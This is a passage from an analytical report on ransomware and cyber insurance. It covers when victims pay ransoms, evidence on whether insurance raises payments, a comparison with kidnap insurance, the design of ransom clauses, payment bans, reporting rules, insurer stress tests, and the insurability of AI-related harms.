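An insurer might also prevent some ransom payments by advancing part of a business-interruption claim in the first week. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry think tank, cites a global study in which 92% of the possible losses that customers reported fell within their cyber cover. A company can therefore usually expect its insurer to cover a loss, but accountants need time to measure lost income, and a small firm may run out of cash first. Researchers who interviewed 41 British victims found that eight had paid a ransom, mainly to avoid bankruptcy.

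A decryption key is worth buying only if the time it saves is worth more than the ransom. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) reports that the broker Willis found the average ransomware event lasts 25 days and costs $5.3 million, or about $212,000 a day. At that rate, the average ransom among Coveware's clients in the third quarter, $1.03 million, equals about five days of loss. This comparison is rough because the two averages describe different companies. The key would probably have to save more than five days, since some of the costs don't depend on time.

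This dependence on circumstances may explain why experts disagree. *How Cyber-Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* (Cartwright, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) uses game theory to classify the ways insurance can push a victim towards or away from paying. The experts interviewed for the paper were sharply divided, but their views could be reconciled once the model allowed for the length of the shutdown, the cost of restoration and the theft of sensitive data.

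### Evidence from victims

The best evidence on payments comes from the Netherlands. In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues analysed 382 attacks, using company reports to the Dutch police from 2019 to 2022 and the case files of an incident response firm. Their hurdle model first estimates the chance that a victim pays anything, then the amount among those who pay.

In the raw data, 44% of insured victims paid, compared with 24% of uninsured ones. The difference disappeared once the model controlled for backups, data theft, revenue, the year and whether the case came from the response firm. But the estimate is imprecise, so insurance could still make payment much more or much less likely. If an uninsured victim had a 24% chance of paying, a similar insured victim's chance could be anywhere from about 9% to 38%, given the model's margin of error.

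One of those adjustments, for contact with the response firm, may also hide part of insurance's effect. Just over half of the firm's clients paid, compared with 21% of victims who only went to the police. Insurers send customers to such firms, so if that contact leads some victims to pay, insurance causes some of those payments, and the adjusted model doesn't attribute them to insurance. But victims in the worst trouble may be the ones who call for help, in which case the adjustment is right.

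The result for the amount paid is clearer. Among victims who paid, insured ones paid about 2.8 times as much as similar uninsured ones, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 5 times. This fits the table above, in which ransom cover raises the maximum the distributor would pay. An underwriter who priced ransom cover using payments by uninsured victims would therefore greatly underestimate its cost.

Some of the 2.8-fold difference in ransom size could come from which companies choose to insure. A company with unusually valuable files has more reason both to buy insurance and to pay a large ransom. Meurs and colleagues could adjust for revenue but not for the value of the files or the cost of an hour offline. Selection can also lower the ransoms that insured companies pay, since insurers turn away companies with poor security, and the customers they accept may find it easier to refuse to pay.

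Backups had the strongest effect on whether victims paid. The University of Twente, summarizing Meurs's 2025 doctoral thesis, says that organizations with recoverable backups are 27 times less likely to pay. In the 2023 model, the same number is an adjusted odds ratio. The raw payment rates differed much less, at 11% with fully recoverable backups and 27% with none.

The highest payment rate, 58%, was among victims who had backups but could not recover anything from them. Criminals "always try to delete backups", Meurs told Computer Weekly. Insurers could shrink this group by testing backups instead of asking about them. If all 78 of these victims had been able to restore their files and had paid at the same rate as others who could, the overall payment rate in the sample would have fallen from 28% to about 19%.

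MacColl and colleagues interviewed 65 specialists in 2021 and 2022 and held a workshop with 49 participants. They found no compelling evidence that insured victims are much more likely to pay, and almost everyone said that insurers do not advise customers on whether to pay. Of the 65 interviewees, 30 worked in the insurance industry and only seven worked for organizations that buy cover. Interviews can help explain how victims decide whether to pay, but they can't measure the effect of insurance on that decision. The game-theory study came from the same seven researchers and drew on the same project, so its interviews don't provide separate confirmation.

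The newest figures come from insurers. Initial demands on Coalition's customers rose 47% in 2025, Recamara reports in *Revealed*, but most of those attacked refused to pay. Coalition credits better backups, tested response plans and its own help with negotiations. Cowbell's claims director told *Insurance Journal* that better preparation was a key reason for its customers' smaller ransoms. These figures show that insured companies can refuse in large numbers, but neither insurer has a comparable group of uninsured companies, so they don't show whether the same companies would have refused without insurance.

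Insurers' files may allow a better test. Many insurers cut ransomware sublimits in 2021 when existing customers renewed their policies. Among customers later hit by ransomware, an analyst could compare how often those who lost cover and those who kept it paid the ransom. The study would need roughly 290 victims in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between payment rates of 20% and 30%. The Dutch data had 75 insured victims, so insurers would probably have to pool their claims data.

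### Whether insurance attracts criminals

If insurance made companies more likely to be attacked, insurers would face more claims as well as larger ransoms. Marsh's *MythBusters*, a 2026 study with the University of St. Gallen, compared clients that bought cyber insurance with similar clients that did not, before and after the purchase. It used more than ten years of records on companies with under $1 billion in revenue. The two groups had similar attack rates before the purchase, and the buyers' rate did not increase significantly afterwards.

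Marsh earns money by selling insurance, and it does not say how many companies it studied. Uninsured companies have less reason to tell a broker about an attack, which probably makes insurance look more dangerous than it is and so strengthens Marsh's result. But some buyers may have improved their security to get cover, which could have hidden a small increase in targeting.

How criminals choose victims supports Marsh's finding. Initial access brokers usually advertise a hacked network by country, revenue, industry and number of devices. MacColl and colleagues found only one advertisement that mentioned insurance. Attackers mostly learn of a policy after breaking in, when it can still affect the size of the ransom.

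*An economic analysis of ransomware and its welfare consequences* (Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Cartwright, 2020) models that pricing problem. A gang can charge every victim the same ransom or adjust it to what each one will pay. Suppose three victims would pay up to $1 million, $400,000 and $100,000. The most profitable single ransom is $1 million, which only one of them would pay. A gang that knew all three limits could collect $1.5 million from the three of them.

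An insurance policy helps a gang estimate the most a victim will pay. Researchers at the security firm NCC Group studied more than 700 negotiations and found that a stolen policy severely limits a negotiator's options. The victim's revenue still matters more, and criminals can look that up in commercial databases. AI tools that sort stolen files make the policy easier to find, so the distributor should keep its copy where a thief on its network can't reach it.

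### The kidnap comparison

Insurers have covered ransoms for kidnapped people for decades, and the political economist Anja Shortland argues in her book *Kidnap* (2019) that they have kept those ransoms down. A small group of insurers, centred on Lloyd's, dominates the business. They reimburse a ransom after the customer has paid it, so the family or employer must first raise the cash. Customers must keep the policy secret. Specialist negotiators start with a low offer and raise it by ever smaller steps, for example from $100,000 to $150,000, $175,000 and $187,500, to suggest to kidnappers that the money will run out near $200,000.

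Shortland calls restraint in paying ransoms "ransom discipline." A family that pays too much too quickly raises the ransom for the next family, so insurers that expect to handle the next case have a reason to prevent such payments.

Cyber insurers have copied parts of the system. They usually reimburse ransoms instead of paying gangs directly, and they send customers to a few response firms that learn how each gang behaves. But MacColl and colleagues found no agreed rules for negotiations. At least one firm reportedly took a percentage of each ransom its clients paid, which gave it a reason to let ransoms rise.

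Insurance is also harder to keep secret from data thieves than from kidnappers, because data thieves often have access to the victim's files and kidnappers rarely do. Shrinking offers won't convince a gang that the distributor's money is running out at $200,000 if it has a document showing cover for $500,000.

Cyber insurers also gain less from discipline, because most victims have no insurance. In the distributor's case, refusing to pay adds $300,000 to the total loss. Suppose that depriving the gang of $800,000 prevented $2 million of later losses among all potential victims. An insurer that covered 1% of them would save only $20,000, so it would lose money by refusing, even though everyone together would gain. When a few insurers dominate a market, they keep much more of the benefit.

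Delay puts pressure on both sides in a kidnapping, because the kidnappers have to feed and guard the hostage and risk discovery every day. A gang with a decryption key gives up almost nothing by waiting except its negotiators' time, and AI could remove the need for that too. Hinton reports that one attacker used hundreds of AI agents to break into print-management servers at 395 organizations. Software could bargain with all of them at once, while one person spending a week on each would need more than seven years.

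There is little public evidence that gangs already use automated negotiators. Even against one, delay helps a victim that is restoring its files, because the decryption key loses value every day. Delay helps much less when the criminals are demanding payment to keep stolen data private, since the data may stay embarrassing for years.

Anonymity further weakens the comparison with kidnapping. A kidnapping group that operates in one region for years has a reputation to protect, and it loses its leverage when it returns the hostage. Ransomware gangs change their names, affiliates move between them, and several people may still hold copies of the same files after the victim pays.

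### What a payment buys

The payment inequality assumed that the gang would keep its promise. If it might not, the victim should pay only if:

ransom < chance that the promise holds × loss that paying avoids

The chance of receiving a decryption key after paying can be high. In 2021, a recovery firm reported that 99% of its clients who paid received a key, according to MacColl and colleagues. At 99%, the most an uninsured distributor should pay is still about $1.1 million. At 50%, it falls to $550,000, so the distributor should refuse the $800,000 demand. Response firms steer clients away from unreliable gangs, so victims without such advice probably receive keys less often.

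Averages also hide unusual failures. In January 2020 Coveware was negotiating with a group that used Dharma, a type of ransomware with a good record of working decryption keys, when the criminals disappeared for weeks. They later said their whole team had been ill. Coveware believed the group was in China and later concluded that the illness might have been COVID-19.

Promises to delete data are much less reliable, because a victim can't check them. When police took down LockBit in February 2024, they found that the gang had kept data it promised to delete. Until then, many lawyers and responders had recommended paying, since LockBit seemed to have a commercial interest in keeping its promises. Little of the data had leaked in the short term, which appeared to support their advice.

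A victim can also pay one criminal and remain exposed to another. In June 2026 a group called Icarus broke into the software company Klue and stole millions of its customers' sales records. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted. A separate criminal group then turned out to have the victims' names and samples of the data, so Klue's customers still faced extortion.

Leaked chat logs from the Silent Ransom Group identified victims who had paid for secrecy. That secrecy had depended on the gang's own security. Coveware's parent company sells backup software, so Coveware has some interest in advising against payment, but the police discovery and the leak support its advice.

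Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a gang will keep its promise to stay silent, since a broken promise comes to light only through a seizure, a leak or a new demand. A rough calculation still helps, though. Suppose the distributor expects $1 million of legal costs after a theft. It must notify regulators and customers whether or not it pays the ransom, so the gang's silence might save it only $300,000 of that. If the gang has an even chance of keeping its promise, the promise is worth $150,000.

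Victims in the Dutch sample paid far more than such reasoning would support. Data theft did not make payment significantly more likely, but it made payments about 4.4 times larger. Thirteen victims with fully recoverable backups accounted for 39% of all the money paid in the sample. They didn't need a decryption key, so many were probably paying for silence, although one or two huge payments could explain much of the total. The attacks happened before the LockBit discovery, and victims may be more sceptical now.

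### Choosing a ransom clause

Writing about the Dutch debate, the law firm Clyde & Co distinguishes whether a victim may pay a ransom from whether an insurer may promise in advance to reimburse it. The insurer makes that promise months before the victim has to decide whether to pay, so its clause can influence how both sides behave during an attack.

The table compares clauses for the same $800,000 demand. It assumes the policy covers lost income and rebuilding in full, except in the last row.

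| Clause | Distributor saves by refusing | Insurer saves if the distributor pays |
|---|---|---|
| Full ransom cover | $0 | $300,000 |
| Distributor bears 25% of the ransom | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| $500,000 ransom sublimit | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| No ransom cover | $800,000 | $1.1m |
| Distributor bears 25% of every loss | −$75,000 | $225,000 |

Coinsurance makes the customer bear a fixed share of a loss. If the 25% share applies only to the ransom, the distributor has a reason to refuse to pay. If it applies to every loss from the attack, the distributor has a reason to pay, because paying is cheaper overall and lowers its share by $75,000.

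The right-hand column shows a conflict of interest. The more of the ransom the distributor bears, the more the insurer gains if the distributor pays, because a quick payment shortens the shutdown that the insurer covers. An insurer that publicly opposes paying ransoms and excludes them from its policies could still profit when its customers pay. Customers should ask who chooses the negotiator and whether the negotiator earns more when they pay.

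Requiring the insurer's consent mainly limits the size of the ransom, which counters the tendency of insured victims to pay more. Under full ransom cover, the insurer would approve $800,000 but should reject $1.5 million, because paying would then cost it $2.5 million in total and refusing only $2.1 million. A sublimit weakens that protection. If the insurer's share of the ransom is capped at $500,000, it saves $600,000 by approving any ransom above that amount, so it has no financial reason to object to a larger one.

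In practice, insurers seldom object to paying a ransom. One American broker told MacColl and colleagues that he had yet to see an insurer overrule a customer's decision to pay. Few policies define when payment is a last resort, and the researchers recommend that insurers agree on minimum conditions, including written evidence that the victim has exhausted the alternatives. Requiring this evidence gives a negotiator a credible reason to delay. The requirement should be quick to meet for a hospital, where each day offline can harm patients.

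Excluding ransoms is the strongest deterrent if the policy covers the shutdown well. If it doesn't, the distributor will pay whatever it can raise, as an uninsured company would. Meurs and colleagues add that a ban on ransom cover might have no effect if other insurance payments leave a victim with enough cash to pay the ransom. Exclusion could also bankrupt some companies, especially small ones that can't restore their files and can't afford the decryption key.

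An insurer can cover ransoms paid for a decryption key and exclude those paid to keep stolen data private. When a gang only steals data, the distributor's systems still work, so the insurer saves little on downtime if the distributor pays. The insurer therefore has less of the conflict shown in the table.

An insurer that wants to keep some cover for ransoms paid to stop the release of stolen data should prefer coinsurance to a sublimit, because a $500,000 sublimit has no effect on smaller demands, such as most of those in the Claude Code campaign. With 25% coinsurance, the distributor would pay $50,000 of a $200,000 demand itself, which gives it a reason to consider whether the attacker's promise is worth paying for.

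## Rules for payments, reporting and insurers' solvency

Ransom cover is useful only if the law lets the victim pay. On 3 December 2026 the British government announced that it would ban schools, councils, hospitals and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). Once that becomes law, ransom cover will be worthless to a British council, and the council will need more cover for downtime. Governments also decide which victims must report attacks and how much capital insurers must hold, which affects both the data underwriters have and the prices they charge.

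### Why ban payments?

A ransom paid by one victim funds attacks on others. An insurer has little reason to refuse to pay, because most of the benefit of refusing goes to companies it doesn't cover. A government is responsible for all of them, so it has a stronger reason to want ransoms refused.

A ban works by making attacks unprofitable. A gang makes money if:

payment rate × average ransom > cost of an attack

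If an attack costs a gang $20,000 and the average ransom is $300,000, the gang breaks even when 6.7% of victims pay. A ban on ransom payments that cut the payment rate from 20% to 5% would reduce the gang's revenue from $60,000 per attack to $15,000, so the gang would lose money. But if AI lowered the cost of an attack to $5,000, the gang would still profit with 5% of victims paying. To stop the attacks, the ban would need enough compliance to push the payment rate below 1.7%.

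The main objection is that some victims can't recover without paying, like the British companies mentioned earlier that paid to avoid bankruptcy. Change Healthcare, which processes US medical claims, reportedly paid $22 million after an attack disabled its systems in 2024, while pharmacies and hospitals struggled to bill for their work. Refusing to pay can also cause harm. That same year, criminals locked the systems of Synnovis, a laboratory company serving London hospitals. Synnovis did not pay, hospitals postponed thousands of appointments, and one hospital trust later named the disruption as a factor in a patient's death.

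A ban also changes what insurers pay. In the distributor's case, with a $500,000 ransom sublimit, the insurer pays $1.5 million if the distributor pays the ransom and $2.1 million if it refuses. If a fifth of such victims pay the ransom, the average claim is $1.98 million. A fully effective ban raises it to $2.1 million, so the insurer's total claims fall only if attacks drop by more than about 6%. The real threshold is probably higher, because the victims who pay tend to be those with the most to lose from a shutdown. If refusing pushed their claims to the $3 million policy limit, attacks would have to fall by 13%.

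Victims can also hide payments. In 2016 the ride-hailing company Uber paid hackers $100,000 and recorded it as a reward for reporting a security flaw. A US jury convicted its security chief in 2022 for his part in the concealment. A company that pays secretly under a ban can't ask the police for help or claim on its insurance, and the gang can also threaten to reveal the payment.

Gangs have a reason to test a new ban on ransom payments by attacking the victims a government would find hardest to abandon. If ministers exempt a hospital in the first month, gangs will learn that hospitals still pay. Writing an exemption into the law has a similar effect, because criminals can see from it which victims to target.

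### Where governments have tried it

Two US states forbid public bodies to pay ransoms. North Carolina's ban, which took effect in 2022, covers state agencies and local governments, including schools. It also forbids them to communicate with the attacker, which rules out negotiating to gain time. Florida's ban, from the same year, covers state agencies, counties and municipalities. Under Ohio's milder 2025 rule, a local government may pay only if its legislative body approves the payment in a formal resolution that explains why paying is in the public interest.

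The bans have not kept criminals away. In 2024 a gang stole data from Florida's health department and published it after the state did not pay. North Carolina's ban did not cover the software company PowerSchool, which paid hackers to delete school records they had stolen in December 2024. In May 2025 extortionists used the same data to threaten North Carolina school districts.

These cases don't show whether the bans reduced the number of attacks, and a single state's figures probably never will. If a state's public bodies suffered 20 ransomware attacks a year and a ban cut that to 15, an analyst would need about 11 years of data on each side of the ban to have a good chance of detecting the fall, and criminals' methods would change several times over that period.

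Italy's experience with kidnapping gives some indication of how a ban on cyber ransom payments might work. In 1991 Italy began freezing the assets of kidnap victims' families so that they could not pay. Kidnappings fell over the following decade, but police were also breaking up the gangs, and some families kept kidnappings secret so that they could still pay.

### The British plan in December 2026

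The British ban is not yet law. The government intends to put it in the National Security Bill and to publish more detail in a National Cyber Action Plan later in December. The £90 million that accompanies the ban will help small and medium-sized businesses, most of which the ban will not cover.

The UK government will tell organizations privately whether they count as critical infrastructure and will not publish a list, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*. Criminals can recognize a school or a hospital, but they may not know whether a particular logistics company is on the list. A government spokesperson did not answer when asked how the ban on ransom payments would deter attackers who can't tell. If the ban stopped one in ten of a gang's targets from paying, and the gang didn't know which, its average takings would fall from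 $60,000 per attack to $54,000, still well above the $20,000 cost. The listed companies would face as many attacks as before and lose the option of paying. Publishing the list would deter more gangs, but it would also show hostile states the country's weak points.

Britain has dropped, or at least stopped mentioning, the broader "payment prevention regime" it committed to in 2025. Victims outside the ban would have told officials before paying, and officials could have blocked payments that broke sanctions law. Prior notice would have given the police a chance to offer a decryption key they already held or to trace the money as it moved. It would also have delayed payments, and an uninsured distributor losing $400,000 of income a week would lose about $170,000 during a three-day review. Under the new plan, victims report payments only after making them.

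### Sanctions as a partial ban

The United States has no general ban on ransoms, but it forbids payments to people and groups on its sanctions list. In September 2021, the Treasury issued an advisory on how this applies to ransomware. Liability is strict, so a victim can break the law without knowing who received the money. The rules also apply to insurers, negotiators and banks that help with the payment. A victim can apply for a licence to pay, but the Treasury refuses by default. It treats a prompt report to law enforcement as a strong reason for leniency.

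The maximum civil penalty is twice the payment or a fixed sum (about $378,000 in 2025), whichever is larger. For an $800,000 ransom, that is $1.6 million. The distributor saves $300,000 by paying, so even if the Treasury caught every violation and always imposed the maximum, paying would be worth the risk unless the gang had more than about a 19% chance of being on the sanctions list. Real penalties are usually lower. An insurer's risk is different because it covers many ransoms. If it reimbursed 100 a year, each with a 5% chance of reaching a sanctioned group, it should expect to break the law five times a year.

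Insurers and negotiators therefore compare the attacker's software, cryptocurrency addresses and messages with those of known groups before anyone pays. Gangs can evade these checks. After the United States sanctioned the Russian group Evil Corp in 2019, the group renamed its ransomware several times and later used LockBit's. AI may weaken these checks further, because a lone attacker who steals data with ordinary tools and writes the demand with a chatbot may leave nothing to compare. An insurer that is strictly liable could still be penalised if that attacker was under sanctions.

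Payments to sanctioned criminals are also illegal in Britain, where the government has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024. But the authorities' first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions became public only in 2026, so companies may reasonably doubt that anyone checks whether payments break the law.

### Who must report what

Governments have more often required victims to report attacks than forbidden them to pay.

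| Rule | Who must report | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| France, since April 2023 | Businesses that want their insurer to pay | A police complaint within 72 hours of learning of the attack |
| New York, since December 2023 | Financial firms the state regulates | A payment within 24 hours, and the reasons for it within 30 days |
| Australia, since May 2025 | Businesses with turnover above A$3 million, and critical infrastructure | A payment within 72 hours |
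| US federal law of 2022, once a final rule takes effect | Mostly larger critical infrastructure companies | A serious incident within 72 hours, a payment within 24 |
| British plan | Medium and large organizations | An attack within 72 hours, and a second report after 28 days |

France's rule gives victims the strongest incentive to comply, because those who miss the deadline may receive no insurance payment for any of their losses from a cyber attack, including the ransom. A French distributor that waited four days could lose its whole claim.

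Under the Australian duty, a company must report a ransom payment even if someone else, such as an insurer or a negotiator, makes it on the company's behalf. The government estimated that only about one in 15 registered businesses would meet the turnover threshold. The law restricts how officials may use the reports against the company, because victims who feared prosecution would say as little as possible.

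Congress passed the US reporting law in 2022 and left the details to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA estimated that its April 2024 draft rule would cover about 316,000 organizations. The reporting duties depend on the final rule, and CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for issuing it.

### Which gaps the reports could fill

The US suspicious-transaction reports that FinCEN compiles show the value of a legal duty to report, since they produced the national totals of incidents and payments used earlier. But a register of payments can't give the payment rate, because it omits victims who refused to pay. Australia's register has the same limitation. If payments fell from 100 to 80, an underwriter could not tell whether there had been fewer attacks or more refusals. The British and US federal rules would record both attacks and payments, the two figures needed to calculate the rate.

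Voluntary reporting is a poor substitute for mandatory reporting. Britain received just over 300 voluntary reports of ransomware in the past year, according to the Cabinet Office. The government's 2025 survey estimated that about 19,000 businesses had suffered ransomware crime in a year. That estimate is uncertain because few respondents had suffered an attack, but voluntary reports plausibly capture less than 2% of cases.

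Compulsory reports could show how often businesses are attacked, whether or not they are insured. Britain has roughly 46,000 private businesses with 50 or more employees. If 460 of them reported an attack in the first year, the frequency would be 1%, which an underwriter could compare with the frequency among insured companies of the same size. A lower frequency among the insured would support insurers' claim that they choose their customers well and improve their security. The second report, after 28 days, would arrive at about the time an average outage ends. It could therefore also record how long the victim was offline, but it would come too early to record lawsuits.

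Analysts can also use two incomplete lists to estimate how many attacks both of them miss. Biologists count fish in this way:

total ≈ (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both

If a government received 400 reports, insurers had 300 claims and 120 victims appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 1,000. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a victim more likely to be on the other. France's rule breaks that assumption, because nearly every insured victim must also file a police complaint. If all 300 claims appeared among the 400 complaints, the formula would give a total of 400, leaving out any victim who had told neither the police nor an insurer. France would need a second list with no link to insurance, such as the names on leak sites, though those mostly leave out victims who paid.

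Currat and colleagues warn that the clearer view of risk that more data gives insurers might lead them to raise prices or restrict cover, leaving some companies uninsured. They also point to efforts to standardize reports, including a common format from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation. Without a common format, a multinational victim may report the same attack in several countries, and an analyst adding up the national figures would count it several times.

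### Testing whether insurers could pay

British and EU rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. For cyber cover, that amount comes from the catastrophe models described earlier, which are too uncertain to rely on alone. Supervisors therefore also run stress tests, in which they specify an event and each insurer estimates what it would lose.

In 2022 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, set three cyber scenarios: a cloud outage, a mass theft of data and a systemic ransomware attack. Insurers were unsure how likely such events were, and some policies had ambiguous wording, according to Actuarial Post's *Bank of England warns Insurers of gaps in cyber response*. The PRA urged the market to agree on how likely the events were and told boards to understand the risk from unclear policy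 wording.

In the next exercise, held over three weeks in May 2026, the PRA presented 25 insurers, including the Lloyd's market, with a simulated sequence of disasters and asked them to respond as events unfolded. The sequence included a market crash, earthquakes, hurricanes, a windstorm and a ransomware attack that halted manufacturers. Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026) gives the results, which the Bank published on 23 November. No insurer fell below its required capital. The market crash did the most damage, cutting the sector's capital from 183% of the requirement to 158%.

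Reinsurance absorbed about 72% of losses across the insured events. The ransomware attack caused fairly modest losses before reinsurance, yet it left insurers with losses in the same range as the natural catastrophes did, so reinsurance seems to have absorbed a smaller share of the cyber loss. One possible reason is that when a moderate loss is spread across many insurers, as with a broad rise in AI-run attacks, each insurer's share stays below the level at which its excess-of-loss cover begins to pay.

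Insurers' estimates of the cyber loss still varied considerably more than three years after the PRA had asked for agreement on likelihood. Several had trouble finding out which technology and suppliers their customers depended on. The PRA also urged cyber insurers to check whether brokers could supply detailed data fast enough in a crisis (Hughes, 2026, *Regulator urges cyber insurers to check broker data flows*). An insurer that sells through brokers may know a customer's industry and revenue but not its remote-access software, which is what it needs to know in the first week of a mass attack.

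Seers and Tinson (2026), in *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test*, report that the industry disliked the format and complained about heavy reporting demands. The PRA has no plans to run another general insurance test before 2029. That is a long gap when an AI model can turn a published flaw into a working exploit in days. The May exercise took place five months before the October surge.

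Between exercises, the Bank of England expects insurers to run reverse stress tests, which work backwards from the insurer's failure. This suits cyber risk because it doesn't require an agreed probability. If the insurer with 10,000 policies held $150 million of capital and bought no reinsurance, 600 extra claims of $250,000 would wipe it out. If 2,000 of its customers used the same remote-access tool, a gang would have to hit 30% of them to cause that many claims. The insurer can then ask whether an attacker with AI could do that before those customers installed a fix, and whether it should sell fewer policies to users of that tool.

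### Bermuda, the EU and the United States

Many of the world's reinsurers are based in Bermuda, so one attack can lead to claims on them from several insurers in different countries. Currat and colleagues report that Bermuda's supervisor requires insurers that cover cyber risk to include events such as a large ransomware campaign or the failure of a cloud provider in their capital tests. It also requires worst-case analyses of systemic cyber events.

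EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, has focused on what policies cover. It warned in 2022 that unclear wording can lead insurers to take on risks unintentionally and charge the wrong price. It has also pointed to the growing concentration of risk in common technologies and service providers.

New York's financial regulator told insurers in 2021 to test themselves against unlikely but realistic catastrophes, including losses under both cyber policies and silent cover. It expects senior managers and the board to approve a formal strategy for measuring the risk. It extended the request to insurers that sell no cyber cover, since they might still have to pay for cyber losses under property or liability policies.

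US state regulators also collect cyber insurance data in a way that supervisors elsewhere could copy. Insurers file a yearly supplement on their cyber premiums, policies and claims, and the NAIC publishes a summary. The claim rates given earlier for primary, excess and endorsement cover come from this supplement. But it doesn't separate ransomware from other claims or record how attackers got in. Because it is yearly, claims from the October 2026 surge will appear in filings due in spring 2027, mixed with those from the quiet months before it.

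### How supervisors reacted to Claude Mythos Preview

Currat and colleagues list responses by supervisors in nine jurisdictions to Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos Preview, most of them made within about six weeks.

| Authority | Response |
|---|---|
| Australia's prudential regulator | Warned that such models would make attacks likelier, faster and larger |
| European Central Bank | Asked banks to look harder for weaknesses, even minor ones, and to plan for severe disruption |
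| Germany's financial supervisor | Began setting up a division for short, targeted IT inspections and called for faster patching |
| Hong Kong's monetary authority | Began forming a taskforce with industry and planned a new resilience test for banks |
| Japan's financial regulator | Met industry with the finance ministry and central bank, and called for faster patching |
| South Africa's central bank | Set expectations for continuous monitoring and for boards |
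| Bank of Spain | Called for better quality control when banks introduce new software |
| Bank of England, Financial Conduct Authority and Treasury | Called on firms to manage flaws, suppliers, access and recovery |
| US Federal Reserve | Asked supervisors to follow developments and talk regularly with banks |

These responses concern the security of financial firms or the way supervisors watch them. None involves asking insurers how much they would owe if criminals obtained a similar model. That is understandable for banking supervisors in the first weeks, but an insurer with perfect security can still fail because its customers were hacked. Currat and colleagues go further in the paper. They think insurers may have to assess customers continuously instead of once a year, and they worry that smaller firms will get AI defences later than large ones.

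In October the Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (Claims Journal, 2026). In November British regulators proposed guidance on how insurers should prepare for and recover from cyber incidents (McGee, *Regulators set cyber expectations as attacks increase*, 2026).

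A test aimed at insurers' customers would need a new kind of scenario, because each of the three 2022 scenarios described a single type of event. An AI scenario could have one gang exploit five unrelated products in a week. If each product had 2,000 users among the 10,000 policyholders and the gang hit 5% of those users, the insurer would face up to 500 claims totaling $125 million.

### Data a regulator could require

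No existing report would let a regulator estimate how much AI adds to extortion losses. Insurers already hold most of the data needed for that estimate, so a regulator could ask them for a short quarterly file in a common format.

| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Policies in force, by customer size and industry | Turns claims into a frequency |
| Dates of break-in, discovery and claim | Puts each attack in the right quarter |
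| Way in, including the product and the flaw's public reference number | Links claims with a common cause |
| Policyholders running that product, and the share that had installed the fix | Measures an attack's reach |
| Hours from break-in to theft or encryption | Shows whether attacks are speeding up |
| Ransom demanded and paid, including zero | Gives the payment rate and the expected ransom |
| Cost by part of the policy, updated each year | Shows lost income early and lawsuits later |
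| Evidence of AI: confirmed, suspected, none found or not examined | Keeps "nobody looked" apart from "no AI" |

The last field is the least important, since few investigators can determine the answer and the other fields would allow an estimate without it. In an invented example, 40% of claims in one year began with a newly published flaw and the other 60% began with bought passwords. The next year, the first group rose 60% and the second rose 10%, so total claims rose 30%. If the 10% rise reflects every cause except AI, such as a growing number of criminals, AI added about 18% to total claims (1.30 ÷ 1.10).

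The 18% estimate could be too low, because criminals also use AI to steal passwords. It could be too high if unusually many flaws were published that year, unless AI found them. The regulator could correct for the number of flaws by comparing claims per exposed policyholder for each flaw, so the file needs to include customers who ran the flawed product but were not hacked.

A regulator could also detect changes that a single insurer can't. An insurer with 50 ransomware claims a year would expect the count to change by about 10 from one year to the next through chance alone, so it could not distinguish a 15% rise from luck. If a regulator pooled 1,000 claims a year, the same rise would be more than three times the chance variation. Clustered attacks would weaken this result, but the regulator could identify the clusters from the product field. With quarterly files, the regulator could publish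 a first estimate of the October surge in early 2027, before most insurers had renewed half of their policies at the new price.

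## Applying the method to other AI harms

The distributor may also run its own AI tools, which could cause losses with no criminal involved. The chatbot on its website could recommend the wrong part, or an AI agent that orders stock could buy ten times too much. An insurer has far fewer past claims for these losses than for extortion, so it needs another way to decide which ones it can cover.

### Berliner's nine criteria

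Insurers have a standard checklist for new risks, which Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982. The table applies his nine criteria to extortion.

| Criterion | What the insurer asks | Cyber extortion |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Do losses happen by chance, outside the buyer's control? | Mostly |
| Maximum possible loss | Could the insurer survive the worst event? | With limits and reinsurance |
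| Average loss | Can it estimate what a claim costs? | Yes, though a few huge claims distort the average |
| Frequency | Does it see enough claims to estimate a rate? | Yes |
| Information | Does the buyer know much more about the risk than the insurer? | Scans and questionnaires narrow the gap |
| Premium | Will buyers pay a price that covers the cost? | Most large firms will, most small firms buy nothing |
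| Limits | Is the cover large enough to be useful? | Yes, except for the largest companies |
| Public policy | Does society accept the cover? | Ransom cover is controversial |
| Law | Is the cover legal? | Yes, apart from payments that sanctions or bans forbid |

The Geneva Association scored generative AI against the same list of criteria in October 2025. Generative AI failed three outright, strained five and passed one, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The failed criteria include maximum possible loss and information.

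The Geneva Association calls its scores subjective, and a single score for the whole technology hides large differences between harms. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores harms separately on a shortened list of six criteria. False answers from a model met all six. The failure of a model that many firms share did not meet three, because the losses would occur together, have no clear upper limit, and cost more to insure than buyers would pay.

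### Four harms compared with extortion

#### Faulty advice from a chatbot

PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that a judge ordered Air Canada to honour a discount its chatbot had invented. That cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars. Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over false statements in its AI search summaries.

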